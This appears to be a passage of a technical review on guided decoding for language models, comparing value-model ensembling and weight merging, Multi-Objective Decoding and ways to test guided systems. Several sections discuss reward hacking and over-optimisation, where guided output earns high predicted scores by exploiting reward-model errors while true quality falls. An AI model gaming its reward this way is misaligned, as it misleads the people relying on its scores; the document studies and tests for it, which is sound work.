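The system chooses among all these moves in proportion to their weights. If it runs long enough, it visits each finished response in proportion to the response's base probability times exp(γ × reward), which is the ideal distribution over whole responses. This result requires accurate scores only for finished responses. Errors in the intermediate values affect how long the process takes, but not how often it visits each response in the long run.

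Suppose a response begins with A or B, each with a base probability of one half, and then ends. Responses that begin with A fail, and those that begin with B succeed. After the first token, the value model gives both an exponentiated score of 0.5, but it correctly scores the finished responses 0 and 1. Ordinary guidance fails half the time. With backtracking, the system always retreats from A, because finishing has a weight of zero. From B, it finishes two thirds of the time and retreats otherwise. It always reaches a successful response, but takes six moves on average, compared with two for ordinary guidance.

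The value model in this example lags by one token, as in the constructed task from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* where backtracking beat ordinary guidance. Backtracking helps less if the value model never lowers its score after a mistake, and it can't correct a faulty final reward. It also complicates any product that shows text as the model writes it, because the system may delete words the user has already read.

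### Switching between checkpoints

A final option is to let several models write parts of the same response. Tuning can weaken some of the pretrained model's abilities, such as giving varied responses and recognizing when to decline to answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore use three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model: pretrained, instruction-tuned and fully aligned. Another language model, the switcher, chooses which version writes the next 50 tokens.

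The switcher's training resembles value estimation. Each checkpoint adds one segment to the same partial response. The system then completes each extended response 32 times, choosing checkpoints at random, and averages the final scores. The switcher learns to predict which checkpoint's segment led to the highest average.

Feng and colleagues tested switching on 18 datasets. They report that it gave the best result on 13 and beat other ways of combining models by an average of 12.9 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a switcher trained for the task scored 39.2, while the best single checkpoint scored 30.6. Switching scored lower than the aligned model at writing poems, 70.3 to 77.7.

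Switching can supply candidates that the main model lacks, because another checkpoint generates them. It also leaves each model's probabilities unchanged within a segment, so it avoids the errors that can arise from adding two models' logits. In the same experiments, proxy tuning scored 2.8 on TruthfulQA, compared with 29.0 for the aligned checkpoint. The main drawback of switching is memory use, since the system has to keep all three checkpoints and the switcher available.

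## Combining several value models by ensembling or merging

Developers may train several value models to predict the same reward and average them so that some of the individual errors cancel. They may also train one model for each objective and weight the models by the user's preferences. In either case, they can use prediction ensembling, which runs every model and averages the scores, or weight merging, which averages the models' parameters and runs the resulting model once.

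Averaging policies to combine their rewards may also reduce the random differences between training runs. Rame and colleagues suspected this in *Rewarded soups* because their averaged policies occasionally outperformed a model trained directly on the weighted reward.

### Averaging models of the same objective

Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. If the errors of n models have the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

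variance of the average's error = variance of one model's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose the estimate of a token's value has a typical error of 0.1, which at γ = 5 changes the token's odds by a factor of 1.65. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error to 0.045 and the factor to 1.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces them only to 0.077 and 1.47, and adding more models cannot bring the error below 0.071.

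Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how far the errors of reward models overlap. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on helpfulness averaged 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses.

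Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining outperformed those whose members shared the same pretraining. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Every member of an ensemble could reward the same fault, such as a formulaic answer or an overly long summary.

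Eisenstein and colleagues combined the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers a response's score when the reward models disagree about it. This could also suit token-level guidance, because value models are most likely to disagree about tokens that were rare in their training data. It isn't possible with merging, because a merged model produces only one score.

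Taking the median can fail because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Three reward models might give scores around 10, 0 and −10 to the same set of responses, and the middle model would then always determine the median. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards zero. A mean doesn't need this correction, since a constant offset cancels when the system compares candidates.

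### Linear mode connectivity

An ensemble can combine any models that score the same text, but merging works only if the models' weights are compatible. Take a tiny network with two weights, a and b:

score = a × b × x

The score is x with weights of (1, 1) and also with weights of (−1, −1), because the minus signs cancel. An ensemble of the two networks therefore outputs x as well. But the average of their weights is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

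Large networks have the same problem. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention layer, which relates each token to the others. The layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves its output unchanged. Averaging the reversed layer with the original would set both matrices to zero.

Starting the models from the same trained weights usually avoids this problem. Suppose two copies of the tiny network begin at (1, 1), and training moves one to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2). Each now outputs 1.2x. Averaging their weights gives (1.1, 1.1), and the merged network outputs 1.21x, which is almost the same.

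The property that makes merging work is linear mode connectivity, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to Frankle and colleagues. In their original study, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, but with the training images in different random orders. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two final sets of weights:

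error barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two endpoints

They counted two networks as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points, and averaged nine repetitions for each network.

When the copies separated at the very start of training, only the smallest network was connected. The ResNet-20 copies classified about 92 percent of images correctly, but error rose to the level of random guessing on the path between them. Separating the copies slightly later solved the problem, after 3 percent of training for ResNet-20 and 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues got the same result when they gave the ResNet-20 copies a full-length training run after the split, so the improvement wasn't due to the copies having less time to drift apart.

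Value models that start from the same pretrained language model begin to diverge long after this early stage, so there is good reason to expect merging to work. The new output layer may be a weak point because it isn't pretrained. Each value model should therefore start with the same output layer, ideally one already trained briefly with the rest of the network frozen.

A low-rank adapter stores the change to a large matrix as the product of two small ones. Averaging the small matrices separately generally doesn't give the average of those products, so a developer who merges adapters should multiply out each pair first and then average the results.

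Merging requires models with shared pretraining, but in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, shared pretraining made the reward models' errors more alike. Models that are easy to merge may therefore correct fewer of one another's mistakes.

### Weight-averaged reward models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of reward models trained for the same objective. They fine-tuned several copies of one language model on the same preferences, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. To make the copies differ more, they started them from different checkpoints of the earlier instruction-tuning run. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run took less compute but was less accurate.

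They tested connectivity using accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. A merged model's accuracy had to be at least the weighted average of its two endpoints' accuracies. Their merged reward models met this condition on data that differed from the training set.

A language model tuned for summarisation with a merged reward model won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one tuned with a single reward model. This result doesn't show that merging is better than ensembling. Merging more reward models, up to ten, delayed the point at which further tuning began to reduce quality.

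Ramé and colleagues claim that averaging the models' weights has an advantage over ensembling when some of the human labels are wrong. Each training run memorises the wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights mainly preserves what the runs have in common.

The tiny network shows how this could happen. Suppose one run has learned a false pattern, with weights (1, 1), and the other hasn't, with weights (0, 0). An ensemble keeps the pattern at half strength, but merging gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so the pattern keeps only a quarter of its strength. A pattern that both runs have learned keeps its full strength either way.

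Merging can therefore suppress whatever only one model has learned. This is useful if the models share an objective, because a pattern that only one run has learned is more likely to be an error. It could be harmful if their objectives differ, because the humour model may be the only one that has learned to recognise humour.

Later work has looked for ways to get the variety of an ensemble with fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a merged reward model built from several specialised subnetworks, reviews two. One puts several output layers on a single shared network, and the other gives each member its own low-rank adapter. The adapter method was more effective against reward hacking in a direct comparison. This fits the finding on pretraining, because the members' errors are likely to differ more when more of the network differs.

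When the value models are linear output layers on a shared frozen network, averaging their weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs. The large network also runs only once per token, so an ensemble adds little computation to guided decoding. However, training for each objective can adjust only its output layer, which may not be enough for a value that is hard to predict.

### How closely merging approximates ensembling

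For networks that differ in more than the output layer, the gap between merging and ensembling depends on how far training has moved the weights. Let d be the change in a model's weights from the shared starting point. For small changes, the value it gives a token is approximately

V(start + d) ≈ V(start) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g measures how much the value changes when each weight changes slightly, and H measures how g changes as the weights change.

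An ensemble averages the values of two models with changes d₁ and d₂, while merging averages the changes first. The term g·d comes out the same in both cases, because it is linear. The remaining difference is

ensemble value − merged value ≈ ½ × μ₁ × μ₂ × (d₁ − d₂)ᵀH(d₁ − d₂)

The gap is zero when all the preference weight is on one model, and for a given pair of models it is largest at equal weights. Halving the distance between the two models reduces the gap to a quarter. The formula is exact for the tiny network, where it gives a gap of −0.01x for the two copies that started from (1, 1) and x for the pair with opposite signs.

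Two models with the same objective have usually learned similar things, so the gap should be small. Models for different objectives are likely to be further apart. Only the part of the gap that varies between candidate tokens affects guidance.

Xie and colleagues accept that a merged value model may produce scores on a different scale, and expect only the ranking of responses to be similar. But the combining rule uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a merged model may need a different γ. The right γ may also depend on the preference weights. In the example of a pattern that only one model has learned, merging at equal weights halves the pattern's strength compared with ensembling. Doubling γ would correct this, but the doubled γ would be too high for a user who puts all the weight on one objective.

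To measure the gap between the ensemble and the merged model without generating text, a developer can score the same few hundred prefixes with both, apply the combining rule to each set of scores, and compute the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities. If the divergence is small for every balance of preferences, the merged model can safely replace the ensemble.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

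When each value model has its own objective, the ensemble's score for a token is the sum of the models' values, each multiplied by its preference weight. For explicit models that predict the mean reward, this score is exactly the mean weighted reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Merging the value models into one can only approximate this score.

Soft values, which implicit value models estimate, don't add up in this way. Suppose half the completions after opening A are funny but unhelpful, and the other half are helpful but not funny. Each has a reward of 1 on one objective and 0 on the other. After opening B, every completion has a reward of 0.6 on both. A user with equal preferences should favour B, because A always gives a weighted reward of 0.5. If the base model chooses each opening half the time, the two calculations give these results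 at γ = 5:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the two soft values | 0.86 | 0.60 | 79% |
| Soft value of the weighted reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 38% |

Each objective's soft value gives A credit for the completions that do well on that objective, but no completion does well on both.

This limitation also applies to Multi-Objective Decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose. It combines tuned policies directly, without a separate base model, by always choosing the token with the highest value of

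product over the models of (model's probability for the token)^(preference weight)

This amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, and is also a form of implicit guidance. The reference probabilities cancel when the base model is the reference model shared by all the policies and γ is 1, because the preference weights sum to one.

When applied to complete responses, the rule gives the optimal policy for the weighted reward if each policy is optimal for its own reward under the same KL penalty. Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time for efficiency and acknowledge that this may reduce performance.

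The KL penalty is essential. Suppose there are four possible responses. The first scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, the second does the reverse, the third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each tuned policy would always produce the response that scores highest on its own objective, and its probabilities would not show that the third response is a better compromise than the fourth. With the penalty, the policies still give every response some probability, and those probabilities reflect the rewards. Merging policies or averaging their predictions is therefore unlikely to work once they have collapsed onto a few responses.

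Shi and colleagues compared their method with Rewarded Soups, which merges the same kind of single-objective policies. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, their method improved the overall reward by 12.8 percent. They also reported better fronts for every pair of these objectives. The later experiments of Xie and colleagues, which also used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, gave a more mixed picture:

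| Objectives | Rewarded Soups, hypervolume | Multi-Objective Decoding, hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 8.538 | 8.224 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.053 | 6.220 |
| Faithful and good summaries | 2.048 | 2.020 |

Ensembling the policies was 2.8 percent better on one task and 3.7 and 1.4 percent worse on the other two. The two studies together don't show that either way of combining policies is generally better.

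Multi-Objective Decoding has a clearer advantage in flexibility. Merging requires models with the same architecture and starting point, while averaging predictions requires only a shared tokenizer. Shi and colleagues used this to combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. The scores are percentages, and the weights are in that order:

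| Model or weights | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 21.95 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 45.12 |

The paper reports improvements of 7.9 to 33.3 percent over the coding model for the last combination, but the combination's arithmetic score is still below those of both larger models. With nearly equal weights, the combination was better at reasoning than any of its members and worse at coding than all of them. A developer therefore needs to test the combination itself at several weights, because the members' scores don't predict how the combination will perform.

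Averaging predictions also works with more extreme weights than merging does. In a test with weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, Multi-Objective Decoding still produced fluent text, while the merged model repeated a single word. The fluent text was increasingly harmful, so a service that lets users set the weights should not allow negative weights on safety objectives.

### Merged value models in *Merge and Guide*

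Xie and colleagues extended the idea of linear mode connectivity to value models with different objectives. Their condition is that, for each objective,

reward with the merged value model ≥ λ × reward with value model 1 + (1 − λ) × reward with value model 2

where λ is the share of value model 1 in the merged weights. If the condition holds, the reward under the merged value model lies on or above the straight line between the endpoints.

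They tested this with explicit and implicit value models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For helpfulness against humour and helpfulness against harmlessness, the curves were clearly concave, rising above the line between the endpoints. For faithfulness against general summary quality, most points were above the line, but a few fell slightly below it.

The condition measures the reward of the decoded text, not the value model's error, so a merged value model could pass the test without working at all. Suppose the unguided base model gets a reward of 2 for both helpfulness and humour. Guiding it with the helpfulness value model changes these rewards to 2.8 and 1, and guiding it with the humour value model changes them to 1 and 2.8. Halfway along the line between these results, both rewards are 1.9. If merging the two value models cancelled their weights and scored every token zero,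 the system would write unguided text and get 2 for both, which is above the line. The test therefore needs the unguided base model as a further baseline.

It also needs a fixed base model. The full system varies the base model with the preference weights, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the base model changed along these curves. If it did, some of the curves' shape could come from changes in the base model.

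The hypervolumes allow a more useful comparison, because they include the unguided system. All these results use Bone Soup, the method for merging policies trained on mixed rewards, to build the base model:

| Objectives | No guidance | Explicit, ensembled | Explicit, merged | Implicit, ensembled | Implicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 9.457 | 10.952 | 10.088 | 9.647 | 9.654 |
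| Helpful and harmless | 6.873 | 7.175 | 7.036 | 7.118 | 7.168 |
| Faithful and good summaries | 2.563 | 2.582 | 2.501 | 2.636 | 2.724 |

Merging the explicit value models reduced hypervolume by 7.9, 1.9 and 3.1 percent. The 1.9 percent figure matches the result for harmlessness but not for humour, although Xie and colleagues report a loss of only 1.9 percent for both assistant tasks.

The losses are larger when measured against the gain from guidance. The merged model kept 42 percent of the ensemble's gain over the unguided system on humour and 54 percent on harmlessness. On summaries, it did worse than the unguided system. These figures don't support treating a merged explicit model as a close substitute for the ensemble.

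Merging the implicit value models improved results by 0.1, 0.7 and 3.3 percent over ensembling them. But the merged version also used the full Bone Soup coefficients and extrapolation, while Xie and colleagues describe the ensemble as a plain sum weighted by the user's preferences.

A version with plain weight averaging is a fairer comparison. Its hypervolumes were 9.614 and 7.022 on the assistant tasks, 0.3 and 1.3 percent below the ensemble, and 2.676 on summaries, 1.5 percent above it. Plain merging therefore approximates the ensemble well for implicit value models, and much of the advantage on harmlessness and summaries comes from the Bone Soup coefficients and extrapolation. Applying the same coefficients to the ensemble would show whether merging itself contributes anything.

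Training on mixed rewards may also explain why the implicit models merged more successfully. Their underlying policies had each trained on both objectives, so they had probably learned much of the same information. Each explicit value model had trained on a single reward, and merging would weaken anything that only one of them had learned. Raising γ for the merged explicit models would test part of this explanation. Xie and colleagues don't report choosing γ separately for merged and ensembled guidance.

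### Whether merging improves control

Xie and colleagues claim that merging also makes the system follow preferences more reliably. They base this on the controllability score, which is the share of pairs of preference settings whose rewards are in the right order.

The paper gives the number of settings as 10, which would form 45 pairs, but the scores fit 11 settings and 55 pairs, as they did in the beam-search results. Several of the reported fronts also contain 11 points. Converting the scores into the number of pairs in the wrong order gives:

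| Objectives | Explicit, ensembled | Explicit, merged | Implicit, ensembled | Implicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Helpful and harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithful and good summaries | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Merging did better than ensembling in three comparisons and tied in the other three. In total, it misordered 6 pairs out of 330, compared with 10 for ensembling. Xie and colleagues describe the merged model's score as substantially higher in a chart caption, but the largest difference in their results table is two pairs. If chance alone decided the three comparisons that weren't ties, all three would favour merging one time in eight. The paper doesn't report repeated runs or error ranges, so the difference could be a small real benefit or chance.

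They also report that merging produced fronts with at least as many points. This is not independent evidence, because a misordered pair usually also removes a point from the front.

Xie and colleagues' explanation, which they haven't tested, is that merging is a form of early fusion. They hypothesise that a merged network develops one coherent way of balancing the objectives, while an ensemble averages scores that may conflict. There are two reasons to doubt this.

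At a single step, an ensemble responds to preferences in an orderly way. With a fixed base model and prefix, each token's score changes linearly as the user shifts weight from helpfulness to humour. Greedy selection can therefore switch only to a token whose humour score minus its helpfulness score is larger. This is not guaranteed for a merged network, because its scores can rise and fall during the same shift. In the full system, the changing base model or later tokens could still make the response to preferences disorderly.

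The results for policies also favor late fusion. Multi-Objective Decoding, a late-fusion method that averages predictions, misordered one pair on the summary task, while Rewarded Soups misordered five. Both methods had perfect scores on the two assistant tasks.

Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the merged explicit system. Its front was better than that of Rewarded Soups on both assistant tasks, but the win rates didn't always rise with the preference weights. Xie and colleagues attribute this to differences between GPT-4's judgements and those of the reward models used in training. The test didn't include the ensemble, so it supports the system as a whole but not the choice to merge the value models.

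### Costs

The strongest argument for merging is computation. An ensemble has to run another guidance model for every objective, while a merged system runs the same number however many objectives there are. If every network is the same size, and the implicit models share one reference model that runs once per token, the total computation relative to the base model alone is:

| Number of objectives | Explicit, ensembled | Explicit, merged | Implicit, ensembled | Implicit, merged | Multi-Objective Decoding |
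|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

In timing tests, Xie and colleagues found that merging nearly halved the generation time. Their formula, which counts a separate run of the reference model for each objective, predicts reductions of 33 percent for two explicit value models and 40 percent for two implicit ones. The merged explicit system took about as long as Multi-Objective Decoding, as the table suggests for two objectives.

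These figures assume the merged weights have already been computed. Each balance of preferences needs its own merged weights, as with merged policies. An ensemble applies the preference weights after the models produce their scores, so it can process requests with different balances together. This may make it more efficient for a busy service.

A developer can also test a merged model against the ensemble, and switch to it to save compute if it gives nearly the same next-token probabilities and the same rewards. If the merged model loses half the gain from guidance, as the explicit models did on humour and harmlessness, smaller value models may be a better way to reduce compute.

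### Misfits that remain after merging

Merging and ensembling change only the guidance, so neither adds to the candidates that the base model proposes. They are also unlikely to improve values learned from another model's continuations. If every value model learned from the same unsuitable responses, the models will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove errors they all share.

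Value models must share a vocabulary before a developer can merge them token by token, but the base model may still use a different one. Ensembling is more flexible for choosing between blocks of text, because each value model can read the finished text with its own tokenizer.

Both methods need to account for differences in scale between the value models. If helpfulness values vary ten times as much as humour values between candidate tokens, equal preference weights will make the guidance mostly favour helpfulness. With an ensemble, the developer can divide each model's scores by their typical spread before adding them. A merged model doesn't give a separate score for each objective, so the developer has to adjust for scale before merging, for example by training every value model on rewards with a similar spread.

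## Testing a guided system before relying on it

Stronger guidance tends to raise the score that the guidance model predicts, even while the text is getting worse. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A developer who has checked that the guidance model fits the base model, ideally with a crossed test, still has to test the whole system:

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
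| Sweep γ and plot reward against KL divergence | Guidance that is faulty, too weak or too strong |
| Score the text with a judge that did not supply the guidance | Reward gained by exploiting errors in the guidance model |
| Read samples at several strengths | Loss of fluency or content that the scores miss |
| Compare with unguided decoding and best-of-N at equal compute | A gain that a simpler method would match |
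| Repeat the training and the sampling | A gain due to chance |

### How over-optimisation happens

Over-optimisation occurs when stronger guidance keeps raising the predicted score after true quality has begun to fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a simple model. They rank the base model's responses by predicted score, from x = 0 for the lowest to x = 1 for the highest, and set the true reward proportional to x¹² × (1 − x). True quality therefore peaks at x = 0.92 and falls to zero at the very top, where high scores are errors. Applying the exponential rule to complete responses, with x as the score, gives these averages:

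| γ | Predicted score | True reward (maximum 1) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 3.61 |

Between γ = 13 and γ = 100, the predicted score rises slightly while the true reward falls by more than half.

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, an effect called the winner's curse. If 20 candidate tokens are equally good and the value model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.19 too high on average, or about 0.4 too high with 32,000 candidates. The base model's probabilities suppress most of those candidates under weak guidance, but strong guidance can promote them. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* reports that maximising an implicit score at every step without limits typically produces degenerate text,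 and restricts the choice to tokens that are plausible under the tuned model. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow system prompts more closely, reranks only tokens that are plausible under the base model.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for over-optimisation with trained reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter reward models to imitate AlpacaRM, an established reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, with and without 25 percent label noise, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each trained model then scored the responses to 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as best-of-N drew more samples. When a trained model's scores consistently conflicted with AlpacaRM's,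 the best setting was no selection.

Scoring errors can matter even when they affect only a few outputs. In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the scores misleading only for the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more samples, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring summary.

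These experiments tested best-of-N and its variants, so they don't show at what γ token-level guidance starts to do harm. *TESS 2* (2025) varied a guidance weight in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A weight of 0.25 raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 3 points, while much larger weights lowered it.

### Sweeping the guidance strength

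The sweep over guidance strength γ should start at 0, where the guided system must behave exactly like the base model under the same decoding rule. If it doesn't, the software has a bug that would distort every later result. The developer can then try strengths such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, continuing until the text clearly deteriorates. If the highest strength tried gives the best result, the range was too narrow.

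At each strength, the developer records the predicted reward, an independent measure of quality and the KL divergence. For a system that samples its tokens, the divergence is the average over guided responses of

sum over tokens of log(guided probability / base probability)

For a greedy system, the useful figure is the increase in divergence from the base model over γ = 0, the setting without guidance. A greedy system gives one response per prompt, so its divergence is minus the logarithm of the base model's probability for that response. If the base model gives the chosen tokens a typical probability of 0.7, a 128-token reply has a divergence of about 46 even without guidance. The limit of 10 that Mudgal and colleagues used for sampled text is therefore meaningless for greedy text.

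It is safer to test the whole range of guidance strengths than to search for a peak in true reward and stop at the first decline. Stopping there would be justified if the true reward, whatever it is, always moved in one direction or had a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove this, but their claim is too broad. Suppose the good responses are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of predicted score, together with the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-N then returns a good response 20 percent of the time with one sample, 28 percent with two, 11 percent with ten and 63 percent with a thousand. The claim holds for best-of-N if true quality has only one peak as the predicted score rises, but a developer can't assume this. The proof also doesn't cover token-level guidance with a learned value model.

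A further result of theirs is more useful. Under the exponential rule for complete responses,

change in true reward per unit of γ = covariance of true reward and predicted score

where the covariance is taken over guided responses to the same prompt. A developer can generate 20 or so guided responses to each of several prompts and have a trusted judge score them. If the responses with higher predicted scores are still better, there is room to increase γ. If they are worse, γ is already too high. For token-level guidance this is only a rough check, because the scores act on tokens and not on whole responses.

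Xie and colleagues report no KL divergence for the guided text, so their results don't show how far guidance moved the text from what the base model would produce, or whether weaker guidance would have achieved nearly the same reward.

### Scoring with an independent judge

In their main results, Xie and colleagues used the same reward models to produce training targets for the explicit value models and to score the guided text. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models agree with human choices only about 73 percent of the time. Human labels are inconsistent too, so not every disagreement is the reward model's mistake, but agreement this low still limits how much a high score can prove.

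Suppose guided replies beat unguided ones in 90 percent of comparisons according to a reward model that agrees with people 73 percent of the time. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, people would prefer the guided reply in about 68 percent of comparisons. The real figure could be lower, because guidance favors text that the reward model overrates. The reward model may also be less accurate on guided text than on the ordinary pairs of responses that the 73 percent comes from.

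Xie and colleagues ran a more independent check with GPT-4. It compared replies from the merged explicit system with those from the fine-tuned starting model, and did the same for Rewarded Soups. The merged system had the better Pareto front on both assistant tasks, which is good evidence that its advantage wasn't just an artefact of the reward models.

The GPT-4 comparison is weaker evidence for guidance, because it left out the unguided Bone Soup model. Bone Soup alone already had a clear advantage over Rewarded Soups in the reward models' scores on both tasks, so GPT-4 might have preferred it even without guidance. The test also didn't cover summaries, the one task on which this form of guidance had reduced the hypervolume.

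The win rates followed the preference weights only roughly. Xie and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between judges may explain this, but chance variation between neighbouring settings could too. Repeating the test on new prompts would help to tell which, because the same reversals should recur only if a mismatch caused them. For a product that offers users a slider, how closely the win rates follow the weights matters more than the size of the Pareto front.

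A second reward model used as the judge is likely to share some of the first one's errors if it was trained on the same preferences or from the same pretrained model. Test prompts should be new to every model involved, because a reward model can be more accurate on its training data. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model agreed with 80.4 percent of the human choices in its training data but only 70.9 percent in the test set. When a language model compares two replies, the developer should run each comparison in both orders, because some judges favour the reply in a particular position. A few hundred human ratings can then show whether the automatic judge is reliable on guided text.

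### Reading the samples

A reader can easily spot some failures that don't show up in the scores. At very high guidance weights, *TESS 2* produced text that was mostly dashes but still earned a high reward from the model guiding it.

Automatic measures of fluency help to find the guidance strength at which text begins to deteriorate. One is perplexity, which is high when a separate language model finds the text hard to predict. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of text from another kind of guided diffusion model on seven control tasks. Perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 on all seven. For sentiment, it was 31 at that weight, compared with 84 without guidance. Perplexity rose at weights above about 1, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task. This guidance didn't come from a value model, so the weights don't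 correspond to values of γ.

Repetitive text is often easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity, and someone should read the replies as well. The reader should compare guided and unguided replies to the same randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which is which, and look for stock phrases, missing facts and abrupt endings. Fifty prompts at each guidance strength are enough to reveal common faults. If a fault appears in none of the fifty, its true rate could still be about 6 percent, so rare but serious faults need a larger, targeted test.

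Loss of content is easy to miss when each objective is judged separately. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 to disregard accuracy and helpfulness when judging humour, so a funny reply that ignores the question can score well. The separate helpfulness score should fall for such a reply, but an average over many prompts can hide a minority of useless replies.

Samples should also be as long as the replies the product will generate. Xie and colleagues' training settings limit assistant replies to 128 tokens and summaries to 48. If their tests used the same limits, small errors had few tokens over which to build up.

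### Comparing at equal compute

The unguided baseline should differ from the guided system only in γ. It is unclear whether this was true in Xie and colleagues' paper. They describe greedy selection for guided decoding but also list sampling settings for text generation, including a temperature of 1. If the unguided models sampled their tokens and the guided ones didn't, some of the reported gain would come from switching to greedy selection. Using the guided system at γ = 0 as the baseline would rule this out.

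Best-of-N is the other essential baseline, and Xie and colleagues don't include it. Their system with one merged explicit value model runs two networks of equal size for every token, so it should be compared with best-of-2, and the version with two separate value models should be compared with best-of-3. The reward models that would choose between the finished replies are small, so they add little computation.

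Best-of-N with two or three replies is a modest standard to beat. On average, the best of N replies falls N/(N + 1) of the way up the base model's reward distribution, which is the 67th percentile for two replies and the 75th for three. A guided system that can't beat this has no quality advantage to justify its extra complexity. The comparison would require only inference, with Bone Soup as the base model and the user's weighted reward as the selection rule. An independent judge should score both methods, because best-of-N, like guided decoding, can exploit a faulty reward.

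Besides counting network runs, the developer should measure time to the first word, total time and memory use on the hardware that will run the product. Best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel, but the user has to wait for complete replies. Guidance takes longer per token but can show text immediately.

### Repeating the runs

Repeated sampling with the same models shows how much the result varies with the random choice of tokens. To learn how much it depends on one particular value model, a developer has to train the value model more than once. This takes more compute, but without it the developer can't know whether retraining would preserve the gain.

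A few repeat runs give only a rough estimate of the average. If results are roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent interval around the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Xie and colleagues report no error ranges, which makes their smaller gains hard to interpret. Explicit guidance raised the summary hypervolume from 2.563 to 2.582, but if the standard deviation between runs were only 0.02, three runs of each system would not be enough to distinguish that gain from chance.

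Choosing the best version after seeing the test results also inflates a gain, by the same winner's curse that affects guidance. Xie and colleagues report that guidance improved hypervolume by an average of 8.13 percent over Bone Soup. That figure matches the average of 15.8, 4.4 and 4.2 percent, which they give as the gains from explicit guidance on the two assistant tasks and merged implicit guidance on summaries. No single version of the system achieved it:

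| Guidance | Average gain over Bone Soup across the three tasks |
|---|---|
| Explicit, ensembled | 7.0% |
| Explicit, merged | 2.2% |
| Implicit, ensembled | 2.8% |
| Implicit, merged | 4.2% |

A developer can reasonably use a different version for each task, but should choose each version on validation data and then measure the gain once on unused test prompts.

### Evidence on current models

The published tests described here used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Xie and colleagues use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in all their guided systems, and Mudgal and colleagues use PaLM 2 in theirs. Both models date from 2023.

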